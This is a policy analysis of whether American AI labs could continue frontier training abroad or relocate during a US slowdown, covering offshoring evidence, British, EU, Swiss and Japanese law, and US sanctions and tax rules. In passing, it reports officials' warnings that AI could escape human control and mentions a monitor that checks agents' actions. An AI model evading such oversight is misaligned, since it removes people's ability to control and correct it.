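Glennon considered 0.42 a low estimate because it excludes both jobs in countries that a company entered for the first time and companies that had hired abroad from the start. Companies already active in at least 15 countries added 0.93 jobs abroad for each unfilled position, probably because their managers and offices there could absorb the extra staff. Google and Meta resemble this group. OpenAI and Anthropic have opened most of their foreign offices since 2023 and have less experience running research across borders.

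Foreign employment grew most in China, India and Canada, and by less in other countries. About 85% of H-1B applications were for Indian or Chinese workers, so companies could often hire similar people in those two countries. In Canada they could employ immigrants who had failed to get a US visa. The growth at existing subsidiaries was in research and development jobs.

### Microsoft in Vancouver

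Microsoft announced a development centre near Vancouver in July 2007, three months after that year's visa lottery. It opened on 10 September with about 50 employees and planned to have 500 within a year, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Software giant opens B.C. development centre*. Research Money reported an initial target of 200 to 300 and as many as 1,000 in the longer term. Microsoft could open a small office within months but needed much longer to build a large one.

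Microsoft's Vancouver office seems to have grown more slowly than the company hoped. In 2014, Microsoft announced a new Vancouver centre with up to 400 extra jobs, which would roughly double its staff in the city. This implies that it had only about 400 people there after seven years, although the 2008 financial crisis may have delayed hiring. When the centre opened in 2016, Microsoft expected its Vancouver staff to grow to more than 750, BC Gov News reported.

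Microsoft said its Vancouver office would help it recruit and keep skilled people affected by US immigration problems, but a spokesman said visas were not the only reason for the expansion (International Business Times carried both statements). One of its human-resources directors listed Canadian talent as the first reason for choosing Vancouver. The city is also a few hours' drive from Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle and in the same time zone, a practical advantage that London lacks.

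### Why a slowdown is a different problem

A visa limit keeps a worker out of the country but doesn't restrict the work, so the engineers Microsoft hired in Vancouver could still use its American code and computers and take instructions from its American managers. A slowdown would forbid the work itself, so an AI company that moved a forbidden training run to London might break the law by giving the team there any American code, computers or instructions.

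If Glennon's ratios applied directly to 1,000 blocked research jobs, 420 or 930 jobs would go abroad. The true number could be well below 420 if the slowdown bound the parent company or if the overseas office couldn't get chips. It could also be higher, because a slowdown could at once idle a whole team of people who already know how to work together, whereas a visa lottery deprived each company of individual recruits.

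The number would also depend on how long the restriction lasts. Companies had years to adjust to the lower visa cap, and their foreign employment kept growing throughout. A six-month slowdown might end before most transferred employees had settled in. Many of the workers in Glennon's study had never moved to the United States, so companies could hire them in Bangalore or Toronto without relocating them from California.

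Glennon's results are more useful as evidence about the companies themselves. When the US visa cap limited their hiring, they moved some skilled work abroad, and those with more foreign experience moved more of it. But most would rather have kept it at home. She notes that US multinationals still spent 85% of their worldwide research and development money in the United States in 2018, many years after the cap was lowered.

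### Small offices with many AI agents

AI agents could change these estimates by letting a few people do more work. Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's main internal platform. Anthropic produced the 26% figure itself from internal messages and documents, and said Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area it measured.

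No company has reported how much agents do for its overseas offices, so what they would add there is a matter of inference. A simple calculation, known as Amdahl's law, gives a rough limit. If agents take over a share *p* of the work and people do the rest at their old speed, the same staff can do at most this many times as much:

1 / (1 − *p*)

If *p* is 26%, the limit is about 1.35, so OpenAI's 30 London researchers could do the work of about 41. If agents took over 90% of the work, the 30 could do the work of 300. Agents also speed up tasks that people still lead, which the formula leaves out, but supervising agents takes time. The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000, which by this formula would require agents to take over 99% of the work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree about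 how far automation will go.

Agents help staff at the head office as much as staff in London, so agents alone would not increase London's share of the work. That share would rise if a slowdown stopped research in California and the company gave its London staff the computing power that California's agents had been using. Judging by OpenAI's figures, one person can probably direct many more agents than most researchers do now. The median OpenAI researcher used over $600 of agent time a day in mid-August, at the prices customers pay, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used over $7,000, nearly 12 times as much.

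If all 30 London researchers worked at the higher rate, they would use as much agent time as about 350 typical researchers. That agent time would cost roughly $210,000 a day, which a frontier developer could easily afford. The 30 would probably produce much less than 350 typical researchers would, because the heaviest users may have tasks that suit agents unusually well. People also stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

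Agents may also make up for some of the know-how that an overseas office lacks. OpenAI's researchers now ask other teams for technical help less often, and their colleagues report that agents are very good at solving problems with the company's research systems. An engineer in London could get an answer without waiting for the San Francisco office to open. But OpenAI found that agents still do very little high-level planning, so a small office would need a few people who could decide which experiments to run and when to abandon them.

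An overseas office would also need chips for its experiments. Agents can write the code for a hundred training runs overnight, but each run takes as much computing power as if a person had written the code. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as agents remove other limits. A London office with thousands of agents and a small cluster would soon have far more ideas than it could test.

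The agents also run mostly in American data centres, so a US rule could cut the London office off from much of its workforce at once. The head office could cut off the agents too, since a company monitor already checks every action Anthropic's agents take before they carry it out.

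## Would Britain, Switzerland, France and Japan let the work continue?

All four countries would probably let the work continue, at least for the first few months. In early December 2026 no law in Britain, France, Switzerland or Japan would have stopped an American company from training a frontier model there, so a host government could allow it by doing nothing. Britain is the hardest of the four to predict. Its officials courted Anthropic in the spring, but by November its prime minister was warning that AI could escape human control, and Britain relies on Washington for access to the best models.

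### British law

Britain has no law on frontier AI, and the government's policy update of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on the subject. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the state body that tests frontier models, can examine a model only if its developer agrees. A company could start a large training run in Britain without asking anyone's permission.

Two parliamentary committees want to change this. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called the existing law "patchy and confused". According to Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, it asked for a dedicated AI act and a body that could test systems before they go on sale and withdraw risky ones. The committee worried mostly about discrimination, privacy and redress, so its proposals would affect the release of models more than their training.

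The proposals in a second report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), would directly affect a London research office. The report lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including weak controls on training and no power to stop unsafe development. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator that could pause high-risk training, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Such a regulator could halt a training run in London that no US order covered. But committees can only recommend laws, and the measures Downing Street announced on 30 November, twelve days after the report, did not include this proposal.

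Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has argued that Britain doesn't need a frontier bill because it has in effect already banned superintelligence. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he told an audience at Labour's autumn conference that the country lacks the electricity and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes training a frontier language model illegal. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said the minister was overstating the law. A developer may train on its own material or anything it has licensed. If it copies other people's work without a licence, the owners can sue, but the developer is unlikely to have committed a crime.

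Copyright law would also do little to restrict an office that uses computers abroad. In the main British case, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over an image generator, then dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. A London engineer who runs a training job on computers in Texas or Norway probably makes no copies in Britain. The law therefore mainly discourages companies from putting training chips in Britain.

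British ministers may soon get some power over AI developers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government tabled an amendment on AI to the bill on 19 October, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Two opinion writers disagree about how much power the amendment would give. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thought it would let ministers inspect developers anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refused. Miller, in *Cyber security*, complained that it only lets the government gather information after someone loses control of an AI agent and an incident follows. When an MP asked for an example of what the amendment would cover, the minister said he might have to reply in writing.

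On Smith's reading, the bill could cover a developer if an energy company or data centre relied on its model. A model still in training has no such customers, so ministers probably could not use the bill to stop a training run in London, even if they applied the clause as widely as she feared.

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 gives ministers a stronger power, but only over deals. They can block, unwind or attach conditions to a transaction in which someone gains control of a company or asset, if they think it threatens national security. Assets include software and other intellectual property. The government first used the act to block a deal in July 2022, when it stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company.

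A US company that gives its London staff a new project isn't buying anything, so ministers could not normally use the act. They might be able to use it if the parent moved ownership of a model into or out of its British subsidiary, since transfers within a corporate group can count. They could then approve the transfer on condition that, for example, the subsidiary kept the weights secure. But the act covers only deals made since 12 November 2020, so ministers can't use it to undo Google's purchase of DeepMind.

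### France and the EU's AI Act

France has no frontier AI law of its own, but the EU's AI Act applies there. Its duties for general-purpose models apply to any company that places one on the EU market, regardless of where the company is based or where it trained the model. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a Paris team could train a model for internal experiments largely outside the act.

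Every provider must document how it built the model, adopt a policy for obeying EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. If training used more than 10²⁵ operations, the act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The provider must also notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market.

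A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which may be before the training run ends. If it intends to sell the model in Europe, it has this duty whether it trains the model in France or the United States, so moving the run to France would make little difference under the AI Act.

A French data centre would carry less copyright risk than a British one. EU law allows commercial developers to copy material for data analysis if they have lawful access to it and the owner has not opted out, although how far this covers training language models is still disputed.

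French governments have wanted AI companies to come to France. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of planned investment, much of it in data centres, and promoted France's plentiful nuclear electricity. In late 2023, France had joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding EU rules on the most general AI models, partly to protect the French company Mistral. Macron leaves office in May 2027, and his successor may have other priorities.

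### Switzerland and Japan

Switzerland is outside the EU, so the AI Act covers Anthropic's Zurich team only through the products the company sells in the EU. In February 2025 the Swiss government decided against a similar general law. It chose to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which mainly concerns public authorities, and to amend existing laws sector by sector. It asked officials for a draft by the end of 2026. The draft would then need a public consultation and a debate in parliament, so new duties are unlikely to take effect soon. The government says it wants to strengthen Switzerland as a place to innovate, protect fundamental rights and increase public trust in AI.

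In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters that they trained on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text). By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly an eightieth of the estimate for Grok 4. An American company would probably need no special permission to train a larger model in Switzerland, although lawyers disagree about whether the Swiss copyright exception for scientific research covers commercial training.

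Japan passed an AI law in May 2025, mainly to promote the technology. The law created an AI headquarters led by the prime minister and directs companies to try to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate harmful uses and give advice, but the law sets no fines and doesn't require approval for training runs or releases. The government says it wants Japan to be the easiest country in the world for developing and using AI. Since 2019, Japanese copyright law has allowed companies to copy works for data analysis, including commercial AI training, unless this unreasonably harms the copyright owner's interests.

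Japan's law may therefore be the most favourable of the four for a training run, but the US labs' Tokyo offices lack the staff to carry one out.

| Host | Law on a training run | Law on release | Government's stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | No permit needed; copyright owners can sue over unlicensed copying in Britain | No frontier law; voluntary testing by AISI | International agreement to keep humans in control of AI |
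| France | EU act exempts research before release; copying allowed unless owners opt out | EU duties on general-purpose models, with fines | Attract AI companies and data centres |
| Switzerland | No AI law; copyright position disputed | Existing general laws; EU duties if sold in the EU | Innovation, fundamental rights and public trust |
| Japan | No permit needed; broad copyright exception | Advice and investigation, without fines | Be the easiest country in which to develop and use AI |

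### How Britain courted Anthropic

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump attacked it online at the end of February. A judge temporarily blocked the designation, but Anthropic still had a second lawsuit pending in April.

City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash* reported that London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, wrote to Dario Amodei within about a week of the blacklisting to invite Anthropic to move to the city. Officials in Britain's science and technology department also drew up proposals, which the Financial Times reported on 5 April. They ranged from a larger London office to a dual listing, in which Anthropic's shares would trade in both London and the United States. One person familiar with the plans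 called the dual listing "the dream". Reuters' *Britain woos Anthropic expansion after US defence clash, FT reports* said that the prime minister's office supported the effort and that officials planned to present it to Amodei when he visited in late May.

Britain got the larger office, which Anthropic announced later in April. But Anthropic may have wanted the space anyway. It was already expanding abroad, and Eastern Eye noted that OpenAI, which had not fallen out with the Pentagon, had announced a new London office days earlier.

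Britain did not get the dual listing. Anthropic chose Nasdaq in the United States and on 3 November appointed RetailBook, an investment platform, to reach British investors, according to Law360's *Anthropic Taps RetailBook For UK Shares Offer As Part Of IPO*. The London exchange missed out on a company whose value is estimated at up to $2 trillion in *Anthropic reveals $80bn loss as AI giant files for blockbuster IPO* (Koopman, 2026). A dual listing would have brought London prestige and trading fees, but US orders would still have bound Anthropic.

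The government had practical reasons to pursue an American company. City AM reported that officials had recently realised Britain had no home-grown competitor to the top US labs, and had announced a £40 million state-backed AI research laboratory. That sum is about 3% of what Alphabet companies paid DeepMind's British company for research in 2024. Feryal Clarke, a former AI minister, told Shehadi that the government regularly spoke to US companies about expanding in Britain and was working on new visas to let them bring in overseas staff.

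In the same month, Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, called for Britain to reduce its "over-dependencies" on foreign technology and back more British AI companies. A bigger Anthropic office would have helped with jobs and skills but done little towards either goal, because the models would still have belonged to an American company.

### How far Britain depends on Washington

Britain had little influence over its access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. After the US government barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Downing Street spent several days lobbying for an exemption. One source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment for Britain (Koopman 2026, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*). US officials indicated that they were more likely to lift the restrictions for every country than for allies alone.

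They did this at the end of June. Anthropic's London researchers had probably regained access to Mythos 5 a few days earlier because they worked for Anthropic, but Britain never got a national exemption, despite its government's request.

A second dispute concerned AISI. The institute was testing Anthropic's Mythos model in April, according to The National's *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute*. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until US officials had checked them. Anthropic did not share Mythos with AISI after that, Bloomberg reported. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI would again get models before their release, according to Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026). The Telegraph said he had lobbied for the change.

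Narayan said he was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models, but he would not promise that the arrangement would last. He told Bloomberg that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The October reversal suggests that Britain can sometimes persuade Washington when it has something to offer in return, in this case skilled testers. AISI has more than a hundred technical experts, and its annual budget is about eight times that of its US counterpart, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But the September request suggests that a US lab would apply a slowdown to its London research office too. If Anthropic withheld a model from an allied government because the White House asked, it would be very unlikely to defy a formal order for the sake of its own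 London staff.

### Why a host might keep the work

A host government that let the research continue could gain jobs, tax revenue and influence. Researchers at the frontier labs are among the best-paid employees in Britain, and some go on to found companies, as David Silver did. British ministers courted Anthropic just after the US president had denounced it, which is good evidence that these gains matter to them. France and Japan have publicly stated similar ambitions. In the 1982 pipeline dispute, France requisitioned a US subsidiary's services to protect an industrial contract.

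A host government would also find it easier to inspect work in its own country. British ministers worried about AI might prefer to have a training team in London, where AISI could get to know its staff, rather than in a Gulf state. According to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, the commentator Tom Ough has argued that Britain could gain leverage over AI by building on open-weight models, which anyone can download, and greatly expanding its data centres. A government that took this advice would have little reason to restrict frontier research at home.

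But Britain's behavior in the spring of 2026 is weak evidence of how it would act in a slowdown. The Pentagon had punished Anthropic for limiting the military's use of its models, so Britain could welcome the company without helping it evade a safety rule. Keir Starmer was also prime minister then, and Andy Burnham, who replaced him in July, has said much more about the dangers of AI.

### Why a host might join the slowdown

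Burnham told a committee of MPs on 30 November that the world was at a "tipping point". He was relying on a letter from AISI, which warned that AI companies might soon build new models without human involvement. AISI also said there was no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If the United States slowed frontier work for this reason, Burnham would find it hard to explain why the same work should continue in King's Cross.

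His government's autumn Budget also gave more than £415 million to AI security, about three times the £140 million for British AI companies and related projects, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*. In September, King Charles hosted AI executives to discuss common principles and planned to ask them for reassurance that humanity would not "lose control of our destiny" (Koopman, 2026, *Musk skips King's AI safety summit with world's biggest tech chiefs*).

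So far Britain has proposed no limit on training. Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the compact would rest on four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. A company could meet all four and still train a larger model every few months. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but he made that promise within weeks of rejecting the idea of a bill for its own sake.

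Burnham could ask the companies to hold back voluntarily while Parliament worked on a law. He spoke to Amodei and Demis Hassabis on 28 November and planned to call Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They can give him information and perhaps promises, but Hassabis no longer manages Gemini, so Burnham would have to ask Google's headquarters in Mountain View to pause its London work.

A host might also join the slowdown because the United States pressed it to. Britain changed course under American pressure over Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. In January 2020 it decided to let Huawei supply parts of its 5G networks, despite strong American objections. In May the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. British security officials concluded that they could no longer be sure Huawei's equipment was safe, and in July ministers banned new purchases and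 ordered operators to remove what they had by 2027. The United States could press a host in a similar way today by threatening its access to AI chips or models.

Japan has followed the United States on chips too. After talks with Washington, it restricted exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, although its manufacturers stood to lose Chinese customers. It has less to lose from joining an AI slowdown, since American labs do little frontier research there. Its reliance on the United States for defence is another reason to join.

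But American pressure could also work against a slowdown. Britain's Labour government promised in November 2024 to legislate on frontier AI within a year and then delayed. According to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*, Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons technology committee, warned that ministers might be trying to please Trump's circle, which opposed AI regulation. Trump still dismisses the need for international guardrails. If Congress imposed a slowdown over his veto, his officials might not ask other countries to copy it, and might object if Britain did.

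Britain would be the most likely of the four to join a slowdown that the US government adopted for safety reasons and asked its allies to match. Its leaders already share the safety concerns, and it has the most frontier research to restrict. It would probably need a new law, which usually takes months, though Parliament can pass an emergency bill in days. Japan would probably follow a firm American request. France would be the most likely to refuse, given its support for Mistral and its record in 1982, but other EU countries might outvote it if they wanted common rules. Switzerland would probably be the slowest, since opponents of a new law there can force a national referendum by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days.

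## Could a US lab leave the United States altogether?

A US lab probably could not leave the United States if the president wanted to keep it there. He could forbid the transactions needed for the move within days, without a vote in Congress. His legal authority would be strong over payments and contracts with foreigners and less certain over model weights. He would have the least power over the researchers, who can travel where they like. Even if the federal government did nothing, a company would face tax rules, reluctant shareholders and, in OpenAI's case, a promise to California's attorney general.

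The most detailed argument that a company exit would fail is the essay that Redwood Research published in early 2026, soon after the Supreme Court ruled on President Trump's tariffs. It has five premises:

1. To become independent, a company would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property. Anything it left behind would give the US government a hold over it.
2. The president can block chip exports under the EAR, and other transactions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Neither power needs new approval from Congress.
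3. The company could not leave in secret. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, but a frontier company would need to move millions.
4. A company that abandoned its American assets would lose its competitive position, unless it was already extremely far ahead.
5. Officials, Congress and the public would want to stop it.

Redwood compares a US lab leaving the country to the weapons maker Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. It concludes that AI companies can't bargain by threatening to relocate, and that the government could stop a lab from leaving much more easily than it could nationalise one.

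The third premise is the easiest to accept. A move would involve thousands of staff, their families, banks and landlords, and a company listed on an American exchange would have to tell its investors. The first premise needs some adjustment because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so they would have to replace their rental contracts rather than ship machines across the Atlantic.

### What IEEPA requires

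Congress passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) in 1977, and most US economic sanctions are now based on it. OFAC, the Treasury office that runs the sanctions, publishes the text as *International Emergency Economic Powers*. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, and can then block or prohibit dealings in any property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

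A move to London would easily involve a foreign interest. If Anthropic created a British parent company and transferred its models there, the parent would be a foreign company with an interest in the models. A British landlord would likewise have an interest in the lease.

The foreign threat is harder to identify when an American company moves to an allied country. The president would have to argue, for example, that Chinese spies could steal the weights more easily in Britain, or that another government might gain control of models the US military uses. Redwood expected the act to cover fears about frontier AI leaving US control.

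The act's history supports that view. *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024), a report for Congress, counts 69 emergencies that presidents had declared under the act by January 2024, 39 of which were still in force. Presidents have used it against people connected with the International Criminal Court, which sits in the Netherlands, a US ally. In 2025 Trump used it to impose tariffs on Canada over illegal drugs. The Supreme Court later ruled that the act doesn't authorise tariffs, but it didn't decide whether the emergency was real.

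A company could challenge an order in court, but it might have to obey while it sued. According to Casey and colleagues, courts have generally held that freezing assets is not a "taking" for which the government must pay, even if the business has to close. But American organisations have won some protection. One federal judge found a freeze unreasonable because the Treasury could have obtained a warrant first. An appeals court found that the Treasury had violated an Oregon charity's right to a fair process, but upheld the Treasury's decision because a fairer process would probably have produced the same result.

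Speakers on a panel at Brookings, a Washington think tank, said such rulings had led the government to make little use of sanctions against Americans in recent years. They also thought a claim for compensation might be stronger if sanctions did great damage to American property. A president who wanted to stop an exit would therefore take less legal risk by prohibiting the transfer of the models and leaving the company's money alone.

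### Weights and the exemption for information

IEEPA does not let the president directly or indirectly restrict exports of "information or informational materials", such as films, publications and news feeds. In 2020 two federal courts stopped the government from restricting TikTok, partly on the grounds that this exemption covers the videos its users exchange. An AI company could argue that its model weights are information too, since they consist entirely of numbers.

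Courts have been less willing to exempt software. Casey and colleagues describe a case in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man who marketed chemical-engineering software to Iranian customers. Another court accepted a rule that software under export controls does not count as exempt information. Model weights are more like this software than like a film, because a company runs them to do work.

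The act's exemption also does not cover items whose export the government controls on certain grounds, including national security. This provision refers to an export statute that Congress replaced in 2018, so how it applies now is open to dispute. Even so, the government would probably be wise to place export controls on the weights before using IEEPA.

A company could lawfully copy its model weights to London until the government told it to stop, because weights generally still need no export licence for Britain. Redwood was too quick to say that moving the intellectual property would be illegal, and a reader objected that weights were not under export control at the time. The June order showed how quickly the government could intervene. Lawfare, a national security law publication, considered weights the item that best fits the export-control powers, although the order also restricted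 access to running models.

Publishing the weights could take them outside both the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and sanctions law, but it would also give the model to every competitor. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the EAR's exception for widely available software parallels the exemption for information in sanctions law.

### The Supreme Court's tariff ruling

The US Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that IEEPA does not let the president impose tariffs. Redwood argued that this ruling would not protect a company trying to leave, because tariffs are taxes and an order not to leave would be a prohibition.

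The majority's reasoning supports Redwood. IEEPA lists nine things a president may do, including "prevent or prohibit" but not raising revenue. The six justices in the majority described these powers as ways of sanctioning foreigners or "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". An American lab transferring its models to a British company would fit the second description.

Three of the six justices also relied on the "major questions" doctrine, under which a president who claims an extraordinary power must show that Congress clearly granted it. They gave weight to the fact that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in half a century. A company could likewise point out that no president has used it to stop an American firm from moving its headquarters to an allied country.

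But the company would need five votes. The other three justices in the majority thought the doctrine unnecessary, and the three dissenters would have allowed the tariffs. The doctrine would also be harder to apply to a company leaving the country, because Congress expressly gave the president power to prohibit transfers of property in which foreigners have an interest.

### Would the government want to stop it?

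Redwood thinks the US government would have the political will to stop a lab from leaving. Its evidence includes the government's 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called AI dominance a matter of national security. The best objection is that the same administration lets Nvidia sell advanced chips to China, which led one reader to doubt that it would stop an American company from moving to an allied country.

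The essay's author replied that this was fair but weak evidence, because chip sales differ from an exit in three ways. Nvidia's profits stay in the United States, the sales make other countries depend on American technology, and the government can stop the sales later. The last difference is the most persuasive, since Washington would struggle to force a lab to return.

The chip policy is also stricter than the objection implies. In January 2026 BIS eased its licence reviews for Nvidia's H200 chip but attached conditions. According to Mayer Brown (2026), sellers must confirm that prohibited parties will not get remote access to the chips. If the customer sells AI services, sellers must also verify the customer's commitment not to transfer model weights without disclosing the transfer. JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* mentions reports that some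 members of Trump's party were working on tighter limits.

Redwood's case has grown stronger since the essay appeared. In June the administration used export law against Anthropic, although the company was not trying to leave the United States.

Redwood also expected Washington to block a move to an ally. It cited American pressure on foreign banks to disclose Americans' accounts, on allies to enforce chip controls against China, and on European companies to obey sanctions against Iran. These cases show that the United States will pressure its friends, but the targets were tax evaders, China and Iran. None involved punishing an ally for hosting an American company's headquarters.

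The president's response would also depend on whether he had supported the slowdown. If he had asked for it, he would have an extra reason to stop a company from leaving to escape it. If Congress had imposed it over his veto, he might enforce the training limit reluctantly, but he would probably still object to the company leaving the country.

### What a company would lose by leaving

One reader of the essay thought the staff could leave without the company, since foreign firms such as Mistral already recruit from US labs and the US government does not object. The author agreed that people could leave, but thought they could not take the company's intellectual property, its money or enough chips with them. The author also thought a mass departure would provoke a stronger reaction than a few people leaving at a time.

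The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not let the president restrict ordinary travel or the payment of living expenses abroad. He could forbid Americans to work for a company he had blocked, but he would have little control over a British or French researcher who had gone home.

To move abroad, a lab would need far more than its researchers. Leicht's *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, written during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, described frontier developers as thin wrappers around their compute. Anthropic had about a million Amazon chips coming into service at one group of sites, while the European Union's whole public supercomputing programme had roughly 57,000 AI processors.

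Another reader suggested that a company could move its headquarters to Europe and keep renting American data centres. Redwood replied that the government could still enforce its restrictions through the cloud providers. Leicht also doubted that a company that had visibly left could keep its American computing. BIS's power over remote access is open to dispute, but an American cloud provider would be unlikely to defy the government for a customer that had just left the country.

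Another objection is that, over two years or more, where companies install new chips matters more than where today's chips are. A company could order new chips for Norway and let its American rental contracts expire. Redwood had anticipated this and argued that the government could threaten to cut chipmakers off from American equipment and software unless they refused the orders.

Redwood's fourth premise is weaker in a US-only slowdown. Both Redwood and Leicht assumed that the departing company's American rivals would continue at full speed. If a slowdown had stopped them all, a company that resumed training abroad with a tenth of its former compute might lose little ground to them, though it could still fall behind Chinese developers. Leaving would therefore be more tempting in a long slowdown than in the political dispute Leicht wrote about, but the company would still need to find the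 chips and the money.

### Taxes

Redwood's essay doesn't discuss tax. American companies used to move their legal headquarters to places such as Bermuda to pay less tax, but Congress made these moves, called inversions, much less attractive in 2004. If the old shareholders own at least 80% of the new foreign parent, US tax law usually treats it as an American company. If they own between 60% and 80%, the parent counts as foreign but the group loses some tax benefits.

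An exception applies to a group that does substantial business in the new country, which means having at least 25% of its employees, pay, assets and income there. Anthropic's London office, with about 200 people in the spring, would fall far short.

A merger could substantially reduce the old shareholders' stake only if the partner were very large. If investors valued Anthropic at $2 trillion, the highest estimate before its listing, it would have to merge with a foreign company worth over $500 billion to bring that stake below 80%, or over $1.3 trillion to bring it below 60%. By comparison, investors valued Mistral at about €12 billion in September 2025.

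The company could instead sell its models and methods to a foreign owner and pay tax on the gain. If they were worth $1 trillion and the company had already deducted almost all of their cost, the federal tax at 21% would be about $210 billion, before any deduction for past losses.

These rules would not forbid a move. A company that cared more about continuing its research than about tax could accept being taxed as an American company. That tax status alone would not subject its London laboratory to a US training limit.

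The president could also block a merger that gave foreigners control of a lab, and wouldn't need to declare an emergency to do so. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, reviews such deals. In March 2018 Trump stopped Broadcom, a chip company then based in Singapore, from buying Qualcomm of San Diego.

### Shareholders and state attorneys general

OpenAI needed the cooperation of two state attorneys general when it restructured in October 2025. A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company and can appoint and remove its directors. The charity and the company are incorporated in Delaware and operate in California, and the two states supervise the charity's assets. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he had secured a commitment that OpenAI would stay in the state.

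OpenAI would therefore need the charity's consent to leave, and one or both states would probably sue. They could argue that the move put charitable assets beyond their supervision or broke the agreement. California could sue even if the White House did not object.

Anthropic has no publicly known comparable agreement with a state, but its American investors include Amazon and Google, which own large stakes and also supply its computing. Both would have to obey a US order and would be unlikely to support a move that risked one. Anthropic's shareholders would also have to vote on a new foreign parent company.

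The timing of stock-market listings made investors still less likely to agree to a move. Leicht argued in the spring that Anthropic wanted to list before OpenAI and attract the first wave of money from large funds. Moving would have meant restarting the listing process on a less favourable exchange, perhaps in late 2027. Anthropic chose Nasdaq and sold its shares as an American company, so a move to London would be awkward to explain to its new shareholders.

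Redwood added that a company in open conflict with Washington could lose access to almost every major bank, including foreign ones that do business in the United States. The company might then struggle to pay salaries in London. European investors would have trouble filling the gap, since American venture capital funds invested several times as much in 2025 as European ones.

### Past threats to leave

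AI companies have threatened to leave a jurisdiction several times, usually when a government was about to regulate them. They have seldom gone.

In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. That September it announced an office in Dublin.

Meta warned investors in February 2022 that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe if it could not send users' data to the United States. It then denied that this was a threat. European regulators fined it €1.2 billion over such transfers in 2023, but Meta stayed. Google told Australian senators in January 2021 that it might withdraw its search engine over a proposed law that would make it pay news publishers. Parliament passed the law with changes, and Google stayed and signed deals with publishers.

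OpenAI gave a similar warning about California in August 2024, when it said that a state bill on AI safety could drive engineers and entrepreneurs away. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill but signed a milder one a year later, and the labs stayed. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the company's restructuring. OpenAI denied any such plan, and the following month it made its promise to Bonta.

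In July 2024 Elon Musk threatened to move the headquarters of SpaceX and X from California to Texas in protest at a state law about transgender pupils, and both companies moved. But they stayed in the United States, and xAI, his AI company, kept its main offices near San Francisco.

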